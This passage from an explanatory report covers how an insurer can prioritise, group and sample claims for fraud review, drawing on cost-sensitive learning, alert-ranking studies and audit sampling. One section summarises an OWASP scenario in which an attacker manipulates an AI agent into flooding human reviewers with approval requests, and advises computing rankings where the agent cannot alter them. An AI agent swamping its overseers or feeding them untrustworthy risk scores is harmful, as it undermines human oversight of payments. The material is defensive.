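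The ranking can change considerably when the insurer can recover mistaken payments. Suppose a garage that the insurer pays monthly submits a $3,000 bill with a score of 0.10. If the insurer could deduct 80% of a mistaken payment from later bills, the expected loss is $60 instead of $300, and the bill ranks below an ordinary claim. This discount does not apply to a payment to a newly opened bank account.

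The chance of detection matters most when the evidence is hard to judge without a site visit. If a convincing forgery cuts that chance to 20%, a six-minute review of the large claim prevents an average loss of $480. A two-hour site visit that costs $80 and detects 90% of such frauds prevents $2,160, so the reviewer should escalate the claim.

The $50 assigned to stopping an honest claim is the least reliable number in the calculation. A week's delay may barely affect a company waiting for a $1,200 refund, while someone who has just applied for benefits may need a much smaller sum to buy food. A payer that counts only its own losses will set this figure too low. Expected-loss ranking also singles out people with large honest claims for review, such as a family waiting for a life insurance payment. Nineteen in 20 claims like the $48,000 one are honest. These claims come first in the queue,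 however, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong can release the money the same day.

The same calculation shows what more staff would be worth. If 400 ordinary claims arrived in a day, all would qualify and the team would leave 100 unexamined, giving up about $106 on each. Another reviewer costs $240 a day and can examine 60 of those claims.

### Costs and capacity in the model itself

Ranking affects only the claims that reach the queue. The insurer's model flags claims with a score of at least 0.05. If the $48,000 claim had scored 0.04, its expected loss would have been $1,920, but the software would have paid it without review. Reviewers would still have received 2,000 claims with an expected loss of $4 each. The insurer should therefore consider the claim amount as well as the score when it decides what to flag.

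Machine learning researchers call this cost-sensitive classification. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Charles Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle that a system should choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, even when another answer is more likely. On the assumptions above, a $40 claim needs a score of at least 0.20 to justify a review, a $1,200 claim about 0.007, and a $48,000 claim about 0.0002. If the insurer applied these thresholds to all 10,000 daily claims, far more would probably qualify than five reviewers could examine, so the length of the list would depend on how many claims they could review.

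Payers usually train a model to classify cases, then send those with the highest scores to investigators. In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren and colleagues criticise this approach because the model ignores how many cases the investigators can take. A team with time for 300 claims needs the right 300 at the top, and it makes no difference how accurately the model scores the 2,000th. They instead trained models directly to rank cases by the profit expected from a limited and uncertain capacity, and report higher expected profit than with classification across a variety of datasets. However, a model trained only to rank may not produce usable probabilities, and without those the payer can't tell where on the list a review stops being worth its cost.

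Learning to defer also chooses who decides each case, by estimating whether the model or a particular person is more likely to be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) adds limits on each person's workload. Its method, DeCCaF, first learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a given kind of case. It needs only one analyst's decision per past case, whereas earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every case. A solver then assigns the whole set of cases to minimise the total cost of errors within the workload limits.

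Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the baselines. The group also published FiFAR, a related dataset of decisions by 50 simulated analysts who differ in their biases and in the features they rely on.

Simulated analysts do not get used to an alert after seeing it 400 times, so these results provide little evidence about alert fatigue. The costs also depend on whether the error is a missed fraud or a wrongly refused applicant, not on the amount of money involved. The idea still applies to the worked case. If one reviewer misses 5% of frauds and another misses 15%, giving the large claim to the better reviewer saves $240 on average, while giving them a $40 claim saves 40 cents.

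### What a badly calibrated score does

A fraud score is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of fraud, so that about one in ten claims with a score of 0.10 turns out to be fraudulent. A payer that sorts by score alone doesn't need calibration, because doubling every score doesn't change the order. Calibration matters once the payer multiplies scores by claim amounts or compares the result with the cost of a review.

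Fraud is rare, so developers often train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims to give it enough examples of fraud. This is a common cause of bad calibration, because the scores come out far too high unless developers correct for it afterwards. The table shows the effect on two claims when fraud makes up 0.5% of real claims and half of the training data.

| Claim | True probability | True expected loss | Uncorrected score | Apparent expected loss |
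|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.40 | $400 | 0.99 | About $990 |
| $3,000 | 0.05 | $150 | 0.91 | About $2,740 |

The scores still rank the claims correctly by how suspicious they are, but ranking them by expected loss now gives the wrong order of importance. The same distortion would raise the small claims' scores from 0.10 to 0.96, making each appear to put $38 at risk. All 2,000 would then seem worth examining, and reviewers would again have too many claims to check. The developer can easily correct the error by converting each score to odds, dividing by 199 (the ratio of honest to fraudulent claims), and converting the result back to a probability.

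A model can also be right on average and wrong about large claims. Suppose the model gave 10,000 past claims a score of 0.05, and 5% of the 9,950 small ones were fraudulent but 15% of the 50 large ones were. The overall rate is about 5%, so a routine check would not reveal the problem, yet the expected loss on the $48,000 claim would be $7,200 instead of $2,400. Checking calibration separately for large claims helps, although 50 claims are too few to measure the rate precisely. If the true rate were 15%, the rate in a sample of that size could easily fall anywhere from 5% to 25%.

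Training the model on reviewers' past decisions can make this worse, because each large fraudulent claim they approve lowers the ranking of similar claims.

### Risk-based alerting in computer security

Security teams have ranked alerts in a similar way since about 2018, a practice called risk-based alerting. Some reported large improvements, such as a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33%, but these were accounts from individual companies. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, present what they call the first systematic evaluation. Traditional risk-based alerting notifies an analyst when a machine's risk passes a fixed threshold. Uetz and colleagues replaced the threshold with a ranking, so analysts could start with the riskiest alert and continue until they ran out of time.

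The ranking combines five signals:

- the severity level that the author of the detection rule assigned
- how many alerts concern the same machine at around the same time
- how many different kinds of alert those include
- how rare this kind of alert is
- how irregularly it occurs

Uetz and colleagues tested the combination on eight sets of alerts, each time using weights taken from the other seven. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for random ranking. Severity alone averaged 0.72 and the combination averaged 0.92.

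In one dataset, only 44 of 9,186 alerts came from a real attack. The combined ranking put 43 of them in the top tenth of the list, compared with about 29 for severity alone. In another dataset, it put 50 of 51 there, compared with about eight for severity alone. These results are impressive for a method that uses no machine learning. But about 95% of the alerts in the first dataset's top tenth were still false, so the rarity of real attacks would still affect analysts' judgement.

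These scores estimate only how likely an alert is to be real. Uetz and colleagues deliberately left out how important the affected machine was because they considered such ratings too subjective. A claims desk has a more objective measure, since every claim states its amount, but it couldn't simply multiply that amount by one of these scores to get an expected loss. Each signal's score averages about 0.5 by design, even where fewer than 1% of alerts are real. The study includes a version of the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each score and the outcome. This version gives true and false alerts equal total weight, so the scores that do best on it are those suited to a setting where half of all alerts are real.

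The individual signals may also work differently for claims. Attacks on a network tend to set off several alerts, so the number and variety of nearby alerts were good signs of a real attack, while rarity did no better than chance. A fraudster, however, may need only one claim. In the worked case, counting nearby alerts would move the 2,000 small claims up the list, which would help if they are a mass fraud but hurt if they are decoys.

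Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and the attack on the one real company was also simulated. The best version of the ranking also uses alerts that arrive afterwards, so it has to wait about half an hour. Without those later alerts, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75. An insurer with a five-day deadline can wait that long. No analysts took part, so it is still unknown whether the ranking reduces alert fatigue.

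### Leaving some alerts unattended

Two mathematical models support the idea that reviewers should deliberately ignore some alerts. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes the first, in which an operator faces a stream of alerts from real attacks and from feints meant to distract. Each new alert draws the operator away from the previous one, and an operator who has too little time to inspect an alert can't decide correctly. The software can reduce the interruptions by prominently displaying only every second, third or fourth alert. The operator never sees the others, and each one missed adds a fixed loss.

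As the software hid more alerts, the operator judged the remaining ones better, and the share of inspections without a correct decision fell to 4%. That minimum follows directly from the accuracy Huang and Zhu assumed for an unhurried operator. The total risk first fell and then rose, so it was lowest when the operator left some alerts unattended. This held only when the loss from ignoring an alert was about as large as the gain from a correct inspection. When the loss was much larger, the operator did best to look at as many alerts as possible, however briefly.

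The software in this model selects alerts by their position in the stream, regardless of their importance, so the whole benefit comes from fewer interruptions.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes software that decides how many of the next alerts to make less noticeable, up to three, based on whether the alert the operator is inspecting looks critical and which part of an industrial plant it concerns. The software learns the best number by trial and error. In simulations, this reduced the risk by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert. The best number in the main test was always three, the maximum allowed, so a higher limit might have helped more. As Huang and Zhu raised the penalty for an unfinished inspection, the best number fell to zero when the current alert looked unimportant, but stayed at three when it looked critical.

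Neither model has been compared with real operators' behaviour, and both rely on assumptions about how stress or lack of time affects decisions. The gain would probably be smaller on a claims desk, where a new claim usually joins a list without interrupting anyone. A manager could apply the same principle by letting the reviewer of the $48,000 claim finish it without messages about the length of the queue.

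### OWASP's defences

In its guide describing an attacker who floods expense-claim reviewers, OWASP advises payers to defend themselves by ordering review queues by risk, automating low-risk approvals and keeping people for high-impact decisions. It also suggests limiting how many notifications and approval requests the software can send, spreading the work evenly among reviewers and giving them short explanations of the AI's decisions. OWASP recommends varying the amount of human oversight with the risk, the system's confidence and the context.

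This agrees well with the expected-loss rule, but it leaves the hardest choices to the payer. The guide doesn't define "low risk." If a payer takes it to mean a low fraud score, the software could approve the $48,000 claim automatically. If the payer takes it to mean a small amount, the software will approve all 2,000 small claims, including any mass fraud among them. With a limit on approval requests, the payer also has to decide whether to pay or hold the requests that no reviewer sees.

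In OWASP's scenario, the attacker has manipulated the AI agent that sends requests to reviewers, so a risk score or explanation from that agent is no more trustworthy than the requests themselves. The payer should take the amount and recipient from the payment record and calculate the ranking in a system that the agent can't change.

### Split claims

A fraudster who learns that the insurer examines large claims first has a reason to submit smaller ones. Vasudevan illustrates this with invented data in *Know Your Enemy*, a 2026 talk for internal auditors. In the example, a company automatically approves invoices below $10,000. One supplier submits four within six days, each for between $9,750 and $9,900, and receives $39,300 without anyone reading them. Vasudevan proposes a rule that flags three or more invoices close to the limit within 14 days.

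Such a rule takes little effort to run and works instantly, but someone could learn its fixed limits. A more general defence is to add up the expected loss on each recipient's recent claims and rank them as a group. If a fraudster divided the $48,000 into 40 claims of $1,200, each with a score of 0.05, the expected loss on each would be $60, half that of an ordinary claim. The total would still be $2,400, which would return the group to the top of the list.

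The same reasoning applies to the 2,000 small claims if they came from one sender. Together they have an expected loss of $8,000, so the group ranks above the large claim.

Adding up claims works only if the payer can tell that they belong together. In another of Vasudevan's invented examples, two suppliers with unrelated names registered two days apart, at adjoining units in the same building and with tax numbers 14 apart, and the same employee approved both. Shared addresses, bank accounts and approvers can reveal such links, but relatives and office neighbours also share addresses, so each added clue also produces more false positives.

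### Why some checks have to be random

Fraudsters can also adapt to a ranking without splitting claims, by submitting claims that rank too low for the payer to examine. In a simple game, a payer receives two claims each day, one for $10,000 and one for $4,000, and has time to examine only one. An examination always detects fraud. A fraudster chooses which of the two claims to submit, and the other is honest. The fraudster knows the payer's policy but not which claim the payer will examine on a given day.

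| Payer's policy | Fraudster's best choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always examine the $10,000 claim | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Always examine the $4,000 claim | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Toss a coin | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Examine the $10,000 claim 71% of the time | Either | $2,857 |

Any fixed order leaves one claim safe for the fraudster. A coin toss removes the safe choice but checks the large claim too rarely, so it loses more than always checking that claim. The best policy checks the $10,000 claim 71% of the time and the $4,000 claim the other 29%, so that the fraudster gains the same amount on average from either.

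Penalties strengthen the case for choosing which claim to examine at random. Under a fixed order, no penalty deters this fraudster, because the payer never examines the fraudulent claim. If the payer instead examines the large claim 61% of the time and the small one 39%, fraud stops being profitable on average once getting caught costs more than about $6,300.

Researchers have worked out such policies for more realistic cases. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (2017), Laszka and colleagues modelled a defender who chooses how to prioritise different types of alert, and an attacker who then picks the attack least likely to be investigated. They tested their method on alerts about access to patient records at a large medical centre. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2020), Tong and colleagues modelled a stronger attacker, who knows the full state of the detection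 system and can respond to it. They trained both sides against each other using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. This produced a partly random policy that performed well in case studies on fraud and network intrusion.

Assuming such a well-informed attacker is cautious, but it can increase losses when the fraudster doesn't adapt. If the fraudster in the small game always submitted the $10,000 claim, a payer that always examined it would lose nothing, while one following the 71% policy would lose $2,857 on average. Few people who exaggerate a repair bill have studied the insurer's ranking. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the highest-ranked claims and a smaller part on claims chosen at random.

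In the worked case, the reviewers have 294 minutes left after examining the 251 worthwhile claims. They could spend that time looking longer at the same claims, which would prevent about $770 more in losses on the assumed detection curve, or examining 49 randomly chosen small claims, which would directly prevent only about $190. The second option prevents about $580 less, but the insurer learns what is in the part of the queue that it was going to pay unread. If a tenth of the small claims are fraudulent, the reviewers should find about five frauds. If nearly all are, they should find more than 40, and the insurer can hold the rest, as long as it waits for the results before paying.

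Random checks also supply outcomes for claims selected independently of the model's output. The insurer needs these outcomes for calibration, and DWP lacks them for its advances. A refinement is to sample claims within a batch with a probability that depends on their value.

### Claims that never reach the top

A strict ranking can leave a low-ranked claim waiting forever. If the insurer holds every flagged claim until someone reviews it, a $40 claim waits behind every new $1,200 claim, and nine in ten of the people waiting are honest.

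The usual remedy is an ageing rule, which raises a claim's priority the longer it waits. If the insurer adds $25 to a claim's expected loss for every working day in the queue, a $40 claim that starts at $4 reaches $129 after five days, just above a new ordinary claim at $120. But all 2,000 small claims arrived on the same day, so the rule would only delay them by a week before they all overtook the ordinary claims together. Even if the team had used its spare time to examine some of them, about 1,750 would remain, enough to occupy all five reviewers for nearly six days. New claims as large as the $48,000 one would still come first, but the ordinary claims, which account for most of the expected loss, would have to wait.

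Setting aside a fixed share of time for the oldest claims avoids this surge but clears the backlog slowly. At 30 a day, 2,000 claims would take 67 working days.

Neither remedy suits claims that aren't worth reviewing. If reviewing a $40 claim costs more than it saves, holding the claim until a reviewer is free only adds to the harm. The insurer should pay such claims once the random checks have found no problems.

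Ageing makes more sense for claims that are worth examining but go unreviewed on a busy day. If a team can review 300 claims a day, and 400 ordinary claims arrive on Monday and 200 on Tuesday, a small bonus for waiting ensures that Monday's remaining 100 don't lose their place to Tuesday's. When 400 arrive every day, the bonus can't help, because the team falls 100 claims further behind each day and the queue gradually reverts to order of arrival. The insurer then has to hire more reviewers or flag fewer claims, and flagging fewer can have legal consequences.

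In Huang and Zhu's second model, the software instead reminds the operator to move on to newer alerts once an alert has passed its maximum allowable delay, because a response would come too late to stop the attack. An insurer, by contrast, can still stop a fraud until it pays the claim, but if the claim is honest, every further day of waiting harms the claimant.

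## Grouping similar claims and sampling a batch

The 2,000 small claims rank above the $48,000 claim if they are ranked by their combined expected loss, but the insurer can only do this if it knows that they belong together. Software can easily find most such groups. It is harder to decide what to do with a group, or to check one that nobody has time to read in full.

### Exact matches

The simplest test is for identical fields, such as two bills with the same invoice number from the same garage. For documents and photographs, the software can calculate a hash, a short number derived from the file's contents, and look for the same hash among earlier claims. The lookup is almost instant however many claims the insurer has stored.

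Exact matching misses copies that have changed even slightly. If someone saves a photograph again at a lower quality, the new file has a different hash. Cleaning up the data first helps a little, for example by writing all dates in the same format and removing spaces from invoice numbers. Exact matches can also have innocent causes, such as a claimant pressing "submit" twice or a garage resending an unpaid bill.

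### How MinHash finds similar text

To find claims that are similar but not identical, the software can use MinHash, which measures similarity without having to compare every pair. *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), a set of lecture notes, credits Andrei Broder with inventing it in 1997. The search engine AltaVista first used it to remove duplicate web pages from its results.

Consider two descriptions of a repair, "replaced cracked wing mirror glass on driver side" and "replaced cracked wing mirror glass on passenger side". The software splits each into overlapping three-word phrases, beginning with "replaced cracked wing" and "cracked wing mirror". Each description has six phrases, and they have four in common, so there are eight different phrases in total. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared phrases divided by the number of different ones:

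J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B| = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

The insurer's 10,000 daily claims form about 50 million pairs, not counting pairs with last month's claims. To speed up the comparisons, MinHash replaces each claim's description with a short list of numbers.

1. A hash function gives every phrase a number that is effectively random. The software keeps only the smallest number for each description.
2. Each of the eight phrases is equally likely to have the smallest number of all. If it is one of the four shared phrases, both descriptions have the same minimum, and otherwise they don't. The chance of a match is therefore 4 in 8, which is exactly the Jaccard similarity, as *LSHBloom* (2024) points out.
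3. The software repeats this with 64 different hash functions. The share of minimums that match is an estimate of the similarity, with a standard error of about 0.06 in this example.
4. It divides the 64 numbers into 16 bands of four, and compares two descriptions directly only if they agree on all four numbers in at least one band. It finds these pairs by sorting the bands into buckets, without going through all 50 million.

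*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the chance that two descriptions with similarity *s* will meet in some bucket, given *b* bands of *r* numbers each:

chance of comparison = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With 16 bands of four, the chance of finding a pair is 99.98% at a similarity of 0.8, 64% at 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.2. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses these settings, although its two example probabilities are slightly lower than its formula gives. Its software then calculates the exact similarity of each pair found, keeps pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8, and merges linked pairs into clusters.

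Settings that work for web pages can fail for claims, which are often much shorter. Changing one word reduced the similarity of the two mirror repairs to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate them. The same change in the middle of a 100-word description would leave a similarity of 0.94. An insurer whose claims have short descriptions needs to lower the threshold or compare smaller pieces of text. It also can't keep one document from each cluster and discard the rest, as the Somali project does, because every claim in a group is a separate request for money.

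### Reused photographs

Pictures need a different kind of fingerprint. Verisk's *Is That Loss Photo Legit* explains that the software has to analyse the pixels because comparing file names is not enough. One common technique shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey squares and records which squares are brighter than their neighbours. Resaving the picture barely changes this pattern.

Verisk (2023), a data company that sells image checks to insurers, found 1,967 duplicates in a sample of 768,000 claim images, or about one in 390. One photograph appeared in 44 claims. The duplicates could be linked to 1,475 claims, on which insurers had paid about $5.3 million, or roughly $3,600 per claim. Nick Hoppenjans, a consultant at a software vendor, calls this sum "fraudulent payments" in a PropertyCasualty360 article, but Verisk doesn't in its announcement. Some duplicates may be innocent, as when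 both drivers in a collision send the same picture to their insurers.

An insurer that searches only its own files will miss a photograph that someone has already sent to a competitor. Verisk therefore compares photographs across insurers, and its 2026 report, *The Democratization of Fraud*, puts the shared database at more than 600 million images. A larger database also creates more chances for false matches, which take up investigators' time, as false positives do for reviewers.

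### Shared accounts, addresses and devices

Claims that look different may still be paid into the same bank account or come from the same phone. Software can treat each claim as a point and connect any two that share such a detail. The connection should count for more when the detail is rarely shared. A bank account that receives money for 40 unrelated claimants is worth checking unless it belongs to a repair garage, but an internet address shared by a whole office is little evidence that claims are related.

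Verisk's *Beyond the Image* (2026) describes a scheme in which someone took over a real customer's policy, claimed to have hit an electric scooter belonging to an invented stranger, and admitted fault. Each claim was fairly small and came from an established customer, and insurers tend to pay such claims quickly. Nineteen reused images, along with repeated stories and overlapping identity details, eventually connected claims in 13 states over ten months. Grouping by policyholder would have found little, because the policyholders were victims of identity theft.

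Sometimes the link between claims is someone other than the claimant. Verisk's *Detect the Undetectable* mentions an appraiser, someone who assesses damage for an insurer, who submitted 170 duplicate photographs over two years, affecting more than $1 million in claims. Both accounts come from a company advertising its product, so they illustrate what such links can reveal without establishing how often they do.

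### Investigating the group

Reviewing the small claims one by one costs more than it saves. If a full review costs $5 in reviewer time and overheads, reviewing all 2,000 would cost $10,000 to prevent an expected loss of $8,000. But a fraud specialist could spend a day on the whole group for perhaps $400, which is worth paying if the specialist prevents more than 5% of that loss.

Whether it does depends on where the $8,000 comes from. There might be 200 separate frauds by people who have never met, in which case exposing one gives no evidence about the others and the specialist's day is largely wasted. Or there might be a 10% chance that one person invented all 2,000 claims. The expected loss is the same, but a single discovery, such as that the garage on the receipts doesn't exist, would expose them all. If the insurer considers these two explanations equally likely, the possibility of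 a common origin accounts for $4,000 of the expected loss, still ten times the cost of looking for one.

The specialist should therefore start with what the claims share, checking, for example, when the receiving accounts were opened, whether the business on the receipts issued them, and whether the receipt numbers make sense side by side. If the specialist phones some of the claimants, they should use phone numbers recorded before the claims, because a fraudster who has taken over a policy will have supplied a new number.

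Auditors extend their checks in much the same way. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, says that auditors who find errors with a common feature, such as a location or product line, may check every item with that feature. It warns that such errors may be intentional. The US standard on sampling in audits of listed companies, *AS 2315* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), notes that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at the implications than discovering an error.

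### When an unlike claim joins the group

Grouping makes a $48,000 claim easier to miss if the software groups claims by something unrelated to the amount, such as the reason for the flag or text similarity. Two 100-word claims that differ only in the amount have a text similarity of 0.94 whether the amounts are $40 and $41 or $40 and $48,000.

Merging linked pairs can also produce a group whose members have little in common. If claim A resembles B, and B resembles C, the software groups all three without requiring A to resemble C. With a threshold of 0.8, the similarity between A and C could be as low as 0.6. After enough links, two claims in the same group may not share any phrases. The software can prevent this by comparing every member with one typical claim and removing those that differ too much.

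The screen can also hide a claim that differs from the rest of its group. If it shows one typical receipt and the words "2,001 similar claims", and that description fits only 2,000 of them, the reviewer has no sign of the one that differs. Opening the first ten rows tells the reviewer little more. *ISA (UK) 530* advises that a block of neighbouring items is rarely a valid sample, because items next to each other tend to be alike and to differ from items elsewhere.

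### Tests before one action may approve a batch

A payer can still allow batch approval if its software first checks that the batch is suitable. The limits in the table are examples for the insurer in the worked case.

| Test | Example limit | Result for the batch of 2,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per claim | $100 | Fails because of the $48,000 claim |
| Maximum total | $10,000 | Fails at $128,000, and at $80,000 without the large claim |
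| Same payee and type of evidence | One payee, one kind of receipt | Unknown, since a shared reason for the flag proves neither |
| No outliers | Nothing above three times the median | Fails, since the large claim is 1,200 times the median |
| Exceptions first | Reviewer decides every exception before the rest | The large claim appears at the top |

The software should block a batch that fails, because a person in a hurry can click past a warning, as Citigroup's trader did. It should also add up the value of the batches a reviewer approves from the same group. Otherwise the reviewer could split $80,000 of claims into eight batches of $10,000, each of which would pass. A group that exceeds the total limit should go to a fraud specialist.

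Requiring a single payee for each batch lets the reviewer check the payee once and apply the answer to every claim, though a common payee also makes it more likely that one person invented all the claims. When 2,000 different people are each owed $40, checking one payee doesn't verify the others. The insurer may still adopt a written policy of paying such claims unread.

A common outlier test flags any claim more than three standard deviations above the average, but it can never flag anything in a group of ten or fewer. For example, if nine claims are for $40 and one is for $48,000, the large claim raises both the average and the standard deviation, so it lies exactly three standard deviations above the average and isn't flagged. Comparing each claim with the median avoids this problem.

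US government agencies have long used a similar arrangement. In *B-227682.2* (1989), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, approved a plan for paying utility bills. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, would estimate each monthly bill from past ones and audit every bill that exceeded the estimate by 15%. It would also audit a random 3% of the rest. If it found an overpayment, it would check the account's earlier bills, review the account annually for five years and recover the money from future bills.

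The housing department later asked GAO whether it could pay for purchases of up to $2,500 first and check a sample afterwards. According to LegiStorm's summary of the reply, *Validation After Payment on a Sampling Basis*, the department had to match its checks to the risk, sample all the small invoices it didn't examine in full, monitor the losses, and have a continuing relationship with the supplier. The last condition rules out most insurance claimants, who may never claim again. In 2003, GAO added that automating part of the process doesn't reduce the legal liability of the official who certifies a payment.

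### Second approvers

A second approver offers real protection only if they check something independently. Federal payment law includes a minimal version of this rule. According to OpenJurist's *31 USC 3521*, an official who disburses money may not audit vouchers for which they are responsible.

Because two reviewers can easily come to rely on each other, the second approver should see the exceptions and the largest claims, not just a total, and should open a random sample before learning what the first reviewer concluded. The team doesn't have time to do this for every claim. Two six-minute reviews of the usual 250 claims would take 3,000 minutes a day, and the team has only 1,800. Even if the insurer requires a second approver only for batches and large claims, some honest claimants will wait over a weekend because the only authorised approver has gone home.

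### Submission limits

The insurer could limit how many claims one sender may submit. If a garage can send 20 a day, it would need 100 working days to submit 2,000, which would give reviewers plenty of time to notice the unusual volume. But after a hailstorm, an honest garage can have 200 repair bills to submit in a week. Hoppenjans reports that US property claims rose by 36% in 2024, partly because claims from catastrophes more than doubled. A strict limit would therefore delay payments most when many people have just lost a car or a roof.

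It is better to accept all the claims and look into any sender who exceeds the limit. Limits also do little against the kind of scheme Verisk describes, where each claim seems to come from a different customer.

### Payment holds

Holding the group's payments gives the specialist time to investigate, but it also delays payment to honest claimants. With a fraud score of 0.10, an average of 1,800 of the 2,000 small claims are honest. If each day of waiting does $1 of harm to each honest claimant, the hold costs $1,800 a day. It can prevent an expected loss of at most $8,000, so it stops being worthwhile after about four days, even if the specialist is certain to uncover any fraud. At $5 of harm a day, holding the group for even one day isn't worthwhile.

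A hold therefore needs an end date, and someone has to decide before then whether to extend it. The insurer can reduce the harm by telling claimants about the delay and releasing claims as soon as the specialist clears them. People who urgently need the money should be able to ask for an individual review. Hoppenjans warns that overloaded fraud units already keep legitimate claimants waiting, and he proposes checking documents when they first arrive. Those checks can also delay an honest claim if the software makes a mistake.

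### A simple random sample

If the insurer can't read a whole batch, it can examine a sample before paying. In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection, so a sample of 41 of the 2,001 claims has about a 2% chance (41 ÷ 2,001) of including the $48,000 claim. To raise that chance to 95%, the team would have to examine 1,901 claims.

Simple random sampling is still a good way to estimate what share of the small claims are fraudulent. But it doesn't account for the size of each claim, and 37.5% of the money in this batch is in one claim.

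### Monetary-unit sampling

Monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar the same chance of selection. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), compares each dollar to a hook that pulls out the whole item containing it. A claim's chance of selection is therefore proportional to its amount.

The insurer first chooses a sampling interval, here $2,000, and a random starting point between $1 and $2,000, say $1,370. The guide describes a method that needs nothing more than an adding machine:

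1. Set a running total to −$1,370.
2. Add the amounts of the claims one at a time.
3. When the total reaches zero or more, select the claim that brought it there.
4. Subtract $2,000 as many times as it takes to make the total negative again, and carry on.

If the small claims come first in the list, this selects the 35th claim, then the 85th, and every 50th after that, for a total of 40 small claims. After the last small claim, the running total is −$1,370, and adding the large claim raises it to $46,630. The insurer selects that claim and has to subtract $2,000 from the running total 24 times to make it negative again.

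The $128,000 batch has 64 selection points, one for every $2,000. The large claim contains 24 of them, and the other 40 fall on 40 different small claims, so the team reviews 41 claims. The large claim is always selected because any claim at least as large as the $2,000 interval must contain a selection point. A $1,200 claim would have a 60% chance of selection, and a $40 claim has a 2% chance.

| Interval | Selection points | Points on the large claim | Distinct claims | Review time | Most fraud a clean sample leaves plausible |
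|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 128 | 48 | 81 | 486 minutes | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | 64 | 24 | 41 | 246 minutes | $6,000 |
| $4,000 | 32 | 12 | 21 | 126 minutes | $12,000 |
| $8,000 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 66 minutes | $24,000 |

The last column uses the AICPA's rule for auditors who expect no errors and accept a 5% risk of wrongly approving the total. They divide the largest error they could tolerate by three to get the interval, so an interval of $2,000 corresponds to a tolerable error of $6,000. If the batch contained more than $6,000 of fraud, at most about 5% of samples would contain none. Sampling at any of the four intervals is certain to select the large claim, so a smaller interval only gives the insurer more information about the small claims.

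When the reviewers find fraud in the sample, they can estimate the total loss. Each small claim in the sample represents 50 small claims, including itself, worth $2,000 in total. If a tenth of the small claims are fraudulent, the sample should contain about four frauds, which implies a loss of about $8,000 across the batch.

Selecting every 50th claim could mislead the insurer if the list has a pattern that repeats every 50 claims, for instance because a garage uploads its bills in blocks of 50. *ISA (UK) 530* tells auditors to check for such patterns. Shuffling the list first removes the problem. Claims with negative amounts, such as corrections to earlier payments, need a separate check because the method can't select them properly.

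### What auditing standards add

Auditors might examine the $48,000 claim individually instead of leaving it to sampling. *AS 2315* directs them to do this for any item where they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling, such as one whose error could by itself exceed the tolerable amount. The claim qualifies at a tolerable error of $6,000. The insurer could review it separately, sample the remaining $80,000 at the same interval, and still have 41 reviews in total.

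In this batch, sorting by amount works just as well to keep the large claim from being missed. Monetary-unit sampling is more useful when amounts vary and no single claim stands out. Suppose the batch contained 40 claims of $1,200 instead of the large one. It would still be worth $128,000 and have 64 selection points, about 24 of them on the $1,200 claims. A simple random sample of 64 would include only one or two of those claims on average.

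The method is old, but AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2025), the latest edition of the guide, still covers it, and *ISA (UK) 530* lists it among the principal ways to select a sample. In August, IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, proposed changes to three related standards on audit evidence, analytical procedures and auditors' responses to risk, but not to the standard on sampling. These rules were written for auditors of company accounts, and a claims department doesn't have to follow them. It can also check the sample before it pays the claims, which auditors usually can't do.

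### What a sample can miss

A reviewer can still miss the fraud in a claim selected for review. *AS 2315* warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to notice an error in the documents. On the detection curve assumed earlier, a reviewer who spends only 48 seconds on the selected $48,000 claim has a 67% chance of missing the fraud.

A sample can also miss fraud among the small claims. *AS 2315* gives an example in which an auditor checks whether staff followed a required procedure, finds no failures in 60 items, and may conclude that the true failure rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. If the insurer reached the same conclusion about fraud in its 2,000 small claims, 100 of them could still be fraudulent. If one thief had submitted 50 of those claims, a sample of 40 would miss all 50 about 36% of the time.

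Good forgeries are a more serious problem. Suppose all 2,000 small claims are fraudulent, but a reviewer who reads a receipt has only a 5% chance of spotting the forgery. All 40 small claims in the sample would pass about 13% of the time. Otherwise, the reviewers would typically find two or three frauds and might put the loss at around $5,000 when it is really $80,000. Reading more receipts one by one would be a slow way to correct that estimate. A specialist who compares the receipts might notice within an hour that they all came from the same template, or that the money goes to accounts opened in the same week.

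## Testing whether the human review still works

Ranking, grouping and sampling determine which claims a reviewer opens, but they don't help if the reviewer then looks at a forged invoice and approves it. A manager can check the approval rate and the size of the backlog every day, but can learn very little from them about whether reviewers are making this mistake.

Suppose two reviewers each handle the insurer's normal queue of 250 flagged claims, 25 of them fraudulent, and each refuses 26. One reads carefully, catches 21 frauds and wrongly refuses 5 honest claimants. The other refuses 26 claims at random and catches two or three frauds. Both approve about 90% of the claims and clear the queue.

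The total value of detected fraud is not a much better guide, because it goes up when more fraud arrives, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of it. To estimate that share, the insurer needs either claims whose correct answer it already knows or a second review of claims that nobody questioned.

### Seeded test claims

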